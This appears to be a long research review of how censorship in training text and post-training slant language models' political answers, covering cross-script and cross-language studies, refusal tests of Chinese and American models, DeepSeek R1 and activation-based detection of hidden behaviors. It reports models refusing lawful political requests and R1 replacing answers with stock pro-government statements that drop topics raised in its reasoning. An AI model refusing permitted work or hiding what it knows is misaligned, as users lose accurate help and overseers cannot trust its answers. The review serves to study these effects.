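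Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent leaks at every stage. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then trained a model with 7.24 billion weights, TypewriterLM, and checked what it knew with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The check doesn't require the model to answer a question. It measures how unlikely the model finds a description of the event and its date:

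surprise in bits per byte = −ln p ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the whole description. Dividing by the length makes short and long descriptions comparable. If a description is 100 bytes long and −ln p is 69.3, the surprise is 1 bit per byte.

TypewriterLM assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B showed little change over time. The same method could test a base model for censorship. If its corpus lacked coverage of an event, the model should assign that event a lower probability than others of similar importance from the same year. A model trained on an uncensored version of the corpus should show a smaller difference.

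Post-training can spoil such a test by reintroducing modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues therefore built their sample replies almost entirely from words in the old source documents. The developers of talkie used the modern model Claude to judge its replies, and after this training one early version replied in lists, like a modern web article. In a censorship experiment, sample replies from an ordinary chatbot could similarly restore deleted facts or teach the model a political stance.

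Developers have built other historical models, including *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for classical Chinese. Ranke-4B is particularly useful for studying omissions because it is a series of models, which have 4 billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper that presents historical models for Polish. Researchers can compare models with neighboring cutoffs to see what changes when a few more years of text become available.

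Training a modern model to forget or ignore what happened after a certain date would be much cheaper than training a new one from scratch, but it doesn't seem to work well. Fittschen, Li and colleagues found in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that models trained from scratch kept historical periods apart better than existing models trained further on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that asking modern models to write as if they lived in the past doesn't produce convincing results. These findings suggest that researchers can't imitate the effect of deleting text by further training a model that has already read it.

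### What a from-scratch test of censorship would need

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains language models from scratch on censored and uncensored versions of the same political text. The main obstacle is getting the uncensored version, because no one can reconstruct everything that Chinese censors deleted or that people decided not to write.

Researchers could test what deletion does to a model by censoring a corpus themselves, so that they know exactly what is missing. They might start with Chinese writing from places with a free press and remove documents according to the mainland's published rules. This would not show how mainland authors would write without censorship.

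A test to separate the effects of deletion from those of flooding would need four versions of the corpus: the original, one with documents removed, one with scripted news added, and one with both changes. All four should contain the same amount of text, and the scripted news should be spread throughout training. The models should also have the same architecture and tokenizer.

Each version would need several training runs, because two models trained on the same corpus can differ by chance. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time for each model, and couldn't afford to repeat their runs. Training four versions three times each at that size would take about 240,000 hours, or about ten days on a thousand processors.

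Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might not learn rare facts that a larger model would learn from the same text. Experiments with small models could therefore overstate how much deletion would damage a commercial one.

The researchers should test the base models before any post-training, both by measuring the probability they assign to text and by having them complete unfinished sentences. The tests should cover the deleted events, similar events that remain in the corpus, and nonpolitical subjects. If a model did worse on all three, the changes to the corpus would have damaged its general ability. If it did worse only on the deleted events, the likely cause would be the missing documents.

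## Comparing one model's answers across scripts and languages

Outsiders can look for the effects of censorship by asking GPT-4o the same question in two languages, even though they can't read its training corpus or retrain it on an uncensored one. A model answers mainly from text in the language of the question. If censors control most of the writing in one language and little of it in the other, the two answers should differ on the subjects that censors care about. Both answers come from the same weights and the same developer, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different models.

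The comparison still has problems because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing, the people who write in each language may hold different opinions, and the developer may have post-trained the model more carefully in one language than in the other.

### One language in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues avoided the translation problem by comparing Chinese written in the mainland's simplified characters with Chinese written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A question can have the same words in the same order in both scripts, but the characters are encoded differently, so a model receives different input.

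Every question had the form "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The researchers used four lists of subjects:

- 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, such as "Tibetan independence" and "Xi Jinping".
- 500 names from a US congressional commission's database of Chinese political prisoners.
- 65 sensitive subjects that the researchers chose themselves, such as Taiwan, Buddhism and Donald Trump.
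- 491 random nouns with no political meaning, as a control.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers asked seven models about each subject ten times in each script. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Llama 3.2 from Meta. The researchers left out Chinese developers' models, which may censor answers deliberately.

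ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, differed between simplified and traditional Chinese characters. The answer in simplified characters described farming, music and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The one in traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide.

### A classifier for sanitized text

The researchers built a program called CensorshipDetector to look for such differences in thousands of answers. It gives a Chinese text a score from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). To make it, they trained XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual language model, to distinguish 587,819 Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. On articles held back from training, it identified the right encyclopedia 99.98 percent of the time.

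That accuracy is too high to come from censorship alone. Most articles in either encyclopedia have nothing to do with politics, so the program must also have learned other differences, perhaps in layout or house style.

The researchers therefore tested it on news. It classified 2,803 of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. Its overall accuracy was 91 percent, while labeling every article censored would have been 60 percent accurate. The average score was 0.93 for state media and 0.13 for the *Times*.

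Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the program detects censorship and not just cultural differences between the encyclopedias. The news test shows that the program learned something that applies beyond encyclopedias. But state media and the *New York Times* also differ in subjects and style, so the program may be recognizing those differences instead of censorship.

The researchers converted all the models' answers to simplified characters before scoring them, so the script itself couldn't affect the result. Vocabulary still could, because Taiwan and the mainland use different words for "software", for example, and converting the characters doesn't change the word. The random nouns check for this. If the program reacts only to regional vocabulary, it should find a similar gap between the scripts for answers about ordinary objects.

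### Four measurements and a control

Besides the classifier's verdicts, the researchers compared refusals, opinion scores and word embeddings.

They found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and excluded them from the other measurements. For the opinion score, a sentiment program rated how positive, negative and neutral each answer was:

opinion = positive score + negative score

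An answer rated 0.5 positive, 0.3 negative and 0.2 neutral has an opinion score of 0.8. The researchers expected lower scores in simplified characters because censorship suppresses opinions. For the last measurement, they trained embeddings on each model's answers and calculated how close the subjects were to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives.

The table shows where the scripts had a statistically significant difference. "Sensitive" means that the difference appeared only for the sensitive subjects, "nouns" only for the random nouns, and "both" for both. For every measurement except refusals, only a difference in the predicted direction counts.

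| Model | Refusals | Opinion score | Classifier | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sensitive | Both | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| GPT-4o mini | Sensitive | Sensitive | Nouns | Neither |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Sensitive | Both | Sensitive | Neither |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sensitive | Neither | Sensitive | Nouns |
| Llama 3.2 | Neither | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sensitive | Sensitive | Neither | Both |
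| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | Neither | Neither | Both |

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models. Of the 28 comparisons, 17 were significant for sensitive subjects and 8 for random nouns. This suggests that censorship contributes to the differences, but the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. The classifier results for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models are the most convincing, because their answers in simplified characters looked more like censored text only when the subject was sensitive. For Llama, the classifier found a difference for nouns as well, so regional vocabulary or style could explain the difference.

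The Claude models showed the opposite of the predicted pattern. The classifier labeled almost none of their answers in simplified characters as censored, but a substantial share of those in traditional characters. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, so the table lists this reversal as "neither".

Refusals are weaker evidence. The researchers treated a difference in either direction as possible censorship bias, but five of the seven models refused more often in traditional characters, the script whose text is less censored. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 4,392 times in traditional characters and 2,665 times in simplified ones. Developers teach models to refuse during post-training, and sexual subjects produced the most refusals, so these counts are probably poor evidence of political censorship in the corpus.

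The opinion score has a different weakness, because it treats praise and criticism alike. Deleting criticism from a corpus should lower the score, but adding propaganda could raise it. The direction of sentiment is more informative. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive about pro-government subjects in simplified characters and about dissidents in traditional ones.

The p-values are probably too small, as in the encyclopedia comparison, here because ten answers to the same question are likely to be similar. There were also more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, so a gap of the same size was more likely to be statistically significant for the sensitive subjects. A better test would check directly whether the gap between scripts is larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns.

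### Asking in English for an answer in Chinese

Ahmed and colleagues then asked the questions in English and told the models to reply in one script or the other. The prompts differed only in the requested script, so any difference in the answers had to come from that request and from writing in that script. Once a model has begun an answer in simplified characters, training text from mainland China has more influence on the rest.

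The differences became smaller for most models but did not disappear. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the languages of the question and the answer both matter. But the control weakens this part of the study. With English questions, 15 of 28 comparisons were significant for sensitive subjects, and 13 of 28 were significant for random nouns. The script of the answer clearly affects what the models write, but it does so nearly as often for random nouns as for sensitive subjects.

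Llama failed to follow the instruction to answer in traditional characters 975 times, compared with 22 times for simplified characters, often because it wrote Chinese in the Latin alphabet. Its two sets of answers are therefore hard to compare.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese and English. This brings back the translation problem, but Beijing doesn't control the comparison language. Their experiment with Llama 2 had shown that scripted news changes answers more in Chinese than in English. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of news, they should also be more favorable to China when asked in Chinese.

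The researchers preregistered the first test. They asked GPT-3.5 about leaders, institutions and political systems, for example whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each question had been asked in, then chose the answer that reflected better on the subject.

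For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time on average. For the 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more flattering in Chinese.

The 52.8 percent is an average, however, and it conceals some large differences. For some questions about other countries, most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese question, and for others most preferred the answer to the English one. A second test helps explain this. The researchers asked four models 828 questions about six countries and had GPT-4o or Claude Opus judge the answers. For China, the answer to the Chinese question was more favorable in these shares of comparisons:

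| Model | More favorable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Questions about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern. For Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5 to 77.8 percent, depending on the model and the country. Chinese state media often defends friendly authoritarian governments, so one would expect this result if it influenced the models. Chinese speakers' pride in their own country would explain the result less easily.

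The larger model from each company had the larger gap. This is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve, although two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. Ahmed and colleagues advise users to choose smaller models to reduce censorship bias, but their results support this only for OpenAI. When asked in Chinese, the smaller models from the other two companies, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed differences on more measurements than the larger models did.

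### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions tend to be blunt, and few people ask a chatbot whether their country is an autocracy, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the models they tested were again more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese.

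The researchers also estimate that about 1.7 percent of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations begin with a question or request about Chinese politics. In 46 of the 98 they read, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a text for work. In another 29, the user wanted information or an opinion. One person asked how to evaluate Li Keqiang, the former premier.

The model's essays may spread a slant further than its answers to direct questions do. A student who hands in one of these essays passes the model's wording on to other readers, and if the essay is later published online, it may end up in the next model's training data.

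### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap between Chinese and English, other countries with controlled media should show a similar one. Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, because one government can influence most of what people write in such a language. This criterion excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic. They also dropped languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which left 37 countries.

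The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. GPT-4o judged which of the OpenAI models' answers was more favorable to the country, and Claude Opus did the same for the Claude models, so two of the four models judged their own answers. When GPT-4o judged the Claude models' answers instead, the results were very similar. The researchers then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

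For countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favorable relative to those in English. The six countries in the lowest category were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. For the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, the answers were about equally favorable in both languages or somewhat less favorable in the national one.

The pattern was much weaker for questions about political leaders, especially with the Claude models. Waight and colleagues think this is because Claude avoids judging politicians. The list of leaders also included opposition figures where there were any, which may have weakened the pattern further. Praise for a dissident politician doesn't favor the government, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether it favors the country.

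The correlation also doesn't show that governments wrote the text that influenced the models. A free press publishes a good deal of bad news about its own country, so some of the correlation may come from critical journalism in Norway rather than state propaganda in Turkmenistan.

### Newer models

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, describes a replication on models current in 2026. Every model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be more positive in Chinese than the older ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. An article on the political science site Good Authority reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

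Results were more mixed for questions about Taiwan's political status. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) asked 17 models ten such questions in English and in Chinese with traditional characters. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided phrases such as "province of China". GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages. Claude Opus 4.5 passed ten in English and eight in Chinese, and Gemini 3 Pro passed ten in English and nine in Chinese.

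Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models. But the published scores differ between the languages for only 12, and ten questions are too few to reliably measure a difference of one or two questions. The only gap Ko found significant was for a DeepSeek model that passed four more questions in Chinese than in English. If each of those four differences were equally likely to go either way, all four would point in the same direction one time in eight.

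GPT-5.2's perfect score is consistent with Messing's results, because two answers can both acknowledge Taiwan's government while one is warmer toward Beijing, and a pass mark doesn't capture that difference. Ko also didn't test simplified characters, where mainland text should have the most influence.

### What else could explain the gaps

Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, to test whether differences in politeness between languages could explain their main result. A model that is more polite in Turkish than in English would be more favorable to every country when asked in Turkish, not just to Turkey. Press freedom generally did not predict how favorable the answers about the United States and China were, so politeness can't explain the main result. Models did tend to be somewhat more favorable to China in the languages of countries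 with less press freedom.

The gap could also come from English, because if English-language media are unusually hostile to authoritarian countries, answers in Turkish could look favorable only by comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a random 30 percent of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. The pattern held for all four models with both comparison languages, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

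National feeling is harder to rule out. Even without censors, people may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. That alone should also make models favor Norway in Norwegian and Estonia in Estonian, but they didn't. National feeling could explain the results only if people in countries with less press freedom feel more warmly about their governments, or at least write as if they do. This is quite possible, perhaps partly because of propaganda and fear.

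Comparing scripts doesn't solve this problem, since many people in Taiwan have their own reasons to dislike the Chinese government. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of text in each script could also contribute. Ko adds that Taiwan's strict copyright law may keep Taiwanese writing out of training data, and that an international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, a label that many commercial websites copy. Both could make a model's answers more favorable to Beijing, though neither is censorship.

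Waight and colleagues also tested childhood vaccination, a subject that has little to do with patriotism. They asked models in 56 languages at what age children should receive particular vaccines, and compared the answers with the official schedules of 59 countries. The results suggest that a model is more likely to give a country's own schedule when few people outside that country speak its language. This supports the idea that official text can dominate a model's answers in those languages, but it doesn't show that censorship has the same effect on political opinions.

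The 37 countries also differ in ways that the choice of comparison language cannot control for. Countries with a free press tend to be richer and more democratic, and models may have learned their languages from different kinds of text. The pattern held with several other measures of media freedom, but those measures are also related to wealth and democracy. The cross-national result is therefore still a correlation. The experiment in which Waight and colleagues added state media to Llama 2's training is still the best evidence that state media can cause such a gap.

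Post-training could also produce a gap. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Ten commercial models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, but 14 percent of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against such criticism.

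This kind of caution could explain a gap between languages only if it affects them unequally, because the comparison is between two answers about the same country. That could happen if the model is more cautious in Chinese than in English, or if the developer trained it to give balanced answers mainly with English examples. None of the controls for other countries or comparison languages rules this out.

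The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how much censorship has affected a model. Scripted news also shifted Llama 2's answers in traditional characters and in English, so the comparison language may be slanted too. A developer could close the gap without changing the corpus by having the model translate every question into English first. A model that is equally slanted in every language has no gap. Messing found, for example, that DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favors China in both Chinese and English.

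## Telling corpus effects from post-training effects

A model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is slanted in Chinese and English alike, may have learned the slant from its corpus or from its developer's post-training. To tell the two apart, researchers use several kinds of comparison:

- **Different developers, same language.** If two models answer the same Chinese questions differently, the cause is something that differs between their developers. That could be post-training, but the developers may also have used different corpora.
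- **One model, different languages.** Censored text should have most influence in the language that the state censors, while a developer's rules can apply in every language.
- **Sensitive and mild topics.** If a model does badly only on sensitive topics, the cause is not a general lack of ability.
- **A base model and its post-trained version.** Both learned from the same corpus, so a difference between them comes from post-training.
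- **Signs of unstated knowledge.** If a model can use a fact that it won't state, the fact is not missing from its weights.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu used the first three comparisons. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, and in each they asked the model to describe a person, event, law or organization. The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site.

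The study tested four Chinese models and five others, most of them in 2023 and the newest two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. The plan was to hold 100 separate conversations with each model in each language and ask all 145 questions in random order each time, which would give 14,500 replies per model in each language. The study tested Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese and got fewer replies from it.

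Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They counted it as completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, with the exact rates from their supplement.

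| Model | Origin | Refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | US | 2.8% | not measured |
| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | not measured |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6% |

The percentages appear to be shares of all replies. If so, BaiChuan's low error rate is misleading, because it answered only 40 percent of the time and about a fifth of those answers were completely wrong. The figure for DeepSeek would be about a third.

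The Chinese models' replies were also shorter on average, but this is weaker evidence. Excluding refusals, ChatGLM's answers were longer than GPT-4's, and much of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote far more than any other model.

Pan and Xu then compared refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese. They did, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu conclude that training text may contribute to the refusals but can't explain all of them.

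That conclusion is sound for refusals. We can infer less from it about slant or missing facts, because a model whose pretraining text never mentioned an event is more likely to make something up than to refuse. The gap between languages is also an unreliable measure of the corpus effect, because post-training can vary by language too.

For the third comparison, Pan and Xu chose 30 milder questions on subjects that people can discuss in China, such as Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often and came closer to the other models. This counts against weak Chinese, a small budget or general caution as explanations, since each would have affected these questions too. But the result doesn't separate post-training from the corpus, because censors also concentrate on sensitive subjects and would leave gaps in the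 corpus in the same places.

Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before China's AI regulations took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the other Chinese models. Censors had already been deleting posts for many years, so if the corpus were the main cause of refusals, ChatGLM should have refused about as often as the others. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

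Some refusals are hard to explain as gaps in knowledge. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. Tourists have written a great deal about Mutianyu, so the model's pretraining data surely covered it. Pan and Xu suggest that the cause may be a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### Ignorance or suppression

Errors are harder to interpret than refusals. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist did so even though Pan and Xu's question introduced him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner. A model that had read almost nothing about him might make this mistake by combining common facts about other laureates. Suppression could also explain it, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that complete inaccuracy can result from filtering as well as from sparse knowledge.

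Another reply in the study looks more like suppression. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and that everyone should obey national laws and protect social stability. A model with no information about Wei would have no particular reason to mention social stability, although the words "democracy activist" in the question could have prompted it.

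Repeated answers might help distinguish guessing from trained evasion. A guessing model should give Liu a different nationality or profession from one attempt to the next, while a trained evasion should vary less. Pan and Xu could check this with their 100 conversations per model, but they report only overall error rates. A better test would measure how unlikely the true biography is under the base model, as Luo and colleagues did with historical events.

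### Changing only the place

Comparisons between developers depend on which models represent each country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared four Chinese-developed models with four American ones on political and nonpolitical requests of similar harmfulness. The difference between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but a gap that size would often arise by chance with so few models. The gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

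They got much clearer results by changing only the place in each request. They wrote 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. In English, the Chinese-developed models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in the invented place.

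Kimi explained how to organize a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and recommended official channels. The model evidently had the knowledge to help, so a gap in what it had learned about petitions can't explain the refusal.

The refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do. Half of the requests asked for help organizing other people, and half only expressed an opinion. The Chinese-developed models refused 60 percent of the organizing requests and 33 percent of the opinion requests. They refused more than half of the organizing requests even when the activity supported the government. In a control set of nonpolitical activities, organizing raised refusals by only 8 percentage points.

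Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern. Censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organize. The models were less selective than those censors, since they refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models, in Chinese, to classify the same requests instead of fulfilling them. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests about China. The other three correctly labeled criticism as not involving mobilization about 95 percent of the time, so their broad refusals don't come from an inability to tell criticism from mobilization.

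The preliminary results in Chinese are hard to explain by censored text alone. If that text were the main cause, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries should be larger in Chinese than in English. It was about 42 percentage points smaller. One reason is that the models more often evaded requests in Chinese without openly refusing them. Such evasions made up 23 percent of replies to political requests in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting them as refusals narrows the difference between the languages but doesn't remove it.

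Liu and colleagues say their experiment can't identify which stage of development produced the pattern. They suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because the rules are uncertain and mistakes can have serious consequences, that the effects of safety training on other subjects may have spread to politics, or that the training text may contribute. The American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, even though Chinese regulators don't control their developers. Uncensored text could make a model more cautious about China, because a model that has read accurate reports about arrests there might treat organizing there as dangerous for the user.

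### DeepSeek and related models

DeepSeek built V3 and the reasoning model R1 on the same base model, so a large difference between them can't come from pretraining. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that none of three models from OpenAI and Meta treated as harmful. V3 gave a refusal or a stock pro-government answer to 13.4 percent of them.

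The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, which set its censorship rate at 100 percent. But R1 also censored many questions that they had not selected this way. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the subjects.

About 97 percent of R1's censored replies to the original questions were stock statements, not refusals. When Naseh and colleagues asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 output a statement that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. R1 normally generates reasoning before its answer, but in these cases the reasoning section was empty. Ordinary web pages don't contain empty reasoning sections, so this behavior very probably comes from post-training. The wording of the statements could have come from state media in the corpus, from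 examples that DeepSeek wrote for post-training, or both.

The researchers also translated the questions, and R1 censored 99.6 percent of its answers in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The Chinese government doesn't control most of what people write in Korean or Farsi, so censored text probably doesn't explain the difference between those two. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect how much attention each language received in post-training. If so, a gap between languages isn't by itself evidence of a corpus effect.

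DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models to imitate R1, a process known as distillation. These models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, censored no more than 0.3 percent of the same questions. Training a model to imitate a censored one therefore doesn't necessarily pass on the censorship, perhaps because few of the examples dealt with sensitive subjects. The test checked only for refusals and stock answers, so it could have missed a milder slant.

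Another way to look for unstated knowledge is to read R1's written reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects on which the authorities had censored articles. For 12 subjects, they got an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning contained words from the subject's name, but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 subjects unrelated to China.

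This is good evidence that R1 sometimes changes the subject between its reasoning and its answer. It's weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model could copy those words from the question without knowing anything about the event. The reasoning would have to include something true that the question didn't mention to show that R1 was withholding a fact. Qiu and colleagues report that R1's final answers also played down transparency, government accountability and public mobilization, which suggests that the answers lost more than the name of the subject.

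Changes to R1's weights provide somewhat better evidence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a version from which developers removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. This version answered sensitive questions without refusing and did nearly as well as the original on standard tests. Removing parameters shouldn't add facts about politics, so any accurate answers must have drawn on what the model had already learned. A version retrained on new political material would not show this, because the new material could have supplied the facts.

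A researcher who tests a model through a company's online service may also be testing the company's filter, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes about DeepSeek's official app. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests 19 models on influence campaigns, found that some of the low compliance it measured for claims critical of China came from providers' filters rather than the models. Running the downloaded weights on a private computer avoids these filters, but the corpus and post-training both remain possible causes of the model's answers.

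### Comparing base models with their later versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct way to isolate the effects of post-training. The comparison won't reveal slant that came from the corpus, because both versions have it. A large difference shows that post-training changed something, but the base model may already have been slanted.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared models by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They first trained a reference model to produce the same activations as the model they were examining on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts each and measured how much their activations differed. If the examined model has an unusual habit that the ordinary prompts didn't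 trigger, the reference model won't have learned it, so their activations should differ most on prompts related to that habit.

They expressed the result for each group as a z-score:

z = (average difference for the group − average for harmless prompts) ÷ standard deviation for harmless prompts

For Qwen2.5, sensitive topics in Chinese politics had a z-score of 4.3 or 5.0, depending on how the researchers measured the difference. One group of these topics ranked first out of 518 groups. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the scores were 1.8 and 0.9. Both models' results were weaker than those for models with a deliberately planted hidden behavior.

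The paper is unclear about which version of Qwen the researchers tested. The appendix describes the test under a heading about base models and says the tested models had received no instruction tuning, which would make the result evidence of a habit learned in pretraining. But the same passage then says the researchers trained the base model to match the activations of the post-trained one. If so, the large difference reflects something that post-training changed.

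The second reading is more plausible. In discussing the paper's limitations, the researchers attribute the difference to post-training. They also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 in the same way as a control, and found no unusual difference on Chinese politics. The Qwen result is therefore best taken as evidence that post-training had a distinctive effect on how the model processes these topics. The researchers don't offer this explanation for the weaker DeepSeek result, so we can't attribute it to either stage.

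Haselhorst and colleagues say that the method can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of post-training. It may also underestimate how much post-training changed the model. The ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations in which Waight and colleagues found hundreds of questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. If the sample included some of these, the reference model could have learned part of the habit that the test was meant to detect.

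*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also looked inside models and found a pattern of activity linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. This means the behavior comes from the weights, not from an outside filter. Pretraining and post-training both change the weights, so the finding doesn't show which stage produced the pattern.

### Evidence from American politics

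No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of Chinese base models' political answers with those of their post-trained versions. The clearest results concern American politics, where government censorship is not the issue.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave questions from two large surveys of American voters to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the models' answers on the same left–right scale as real voters' answers. The average strong Democrat in the 2022 survey scored −3.06 on this scale.

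The base models were near the center, except that Llama leaned toward the Democrats in the 2022 survey (−1.73). After post-training, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2022 survey, Qwen's score moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon's 2.9 and Llama's 1.0. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced or greatly strengthened the slant.

These base models scored near the center because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so a central score doesn't mean that a base model holds moderate views. Base models are also difficult to survey. The researchers dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it chose whichever answer came first.

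*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the corpus a larger role. The researchers sampled the English text used to train three open models and used other models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the post-training data for OLMo 3, they were 4.5 to 6.3 times as common, although a smaller share of the documents was political.

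The researchers also compared the positions in the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment. OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, but less strongly. The correlation between data and model was 0.92 for the base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. This suggests that post-training strengthened leanings the model had already acquired in pretraining.

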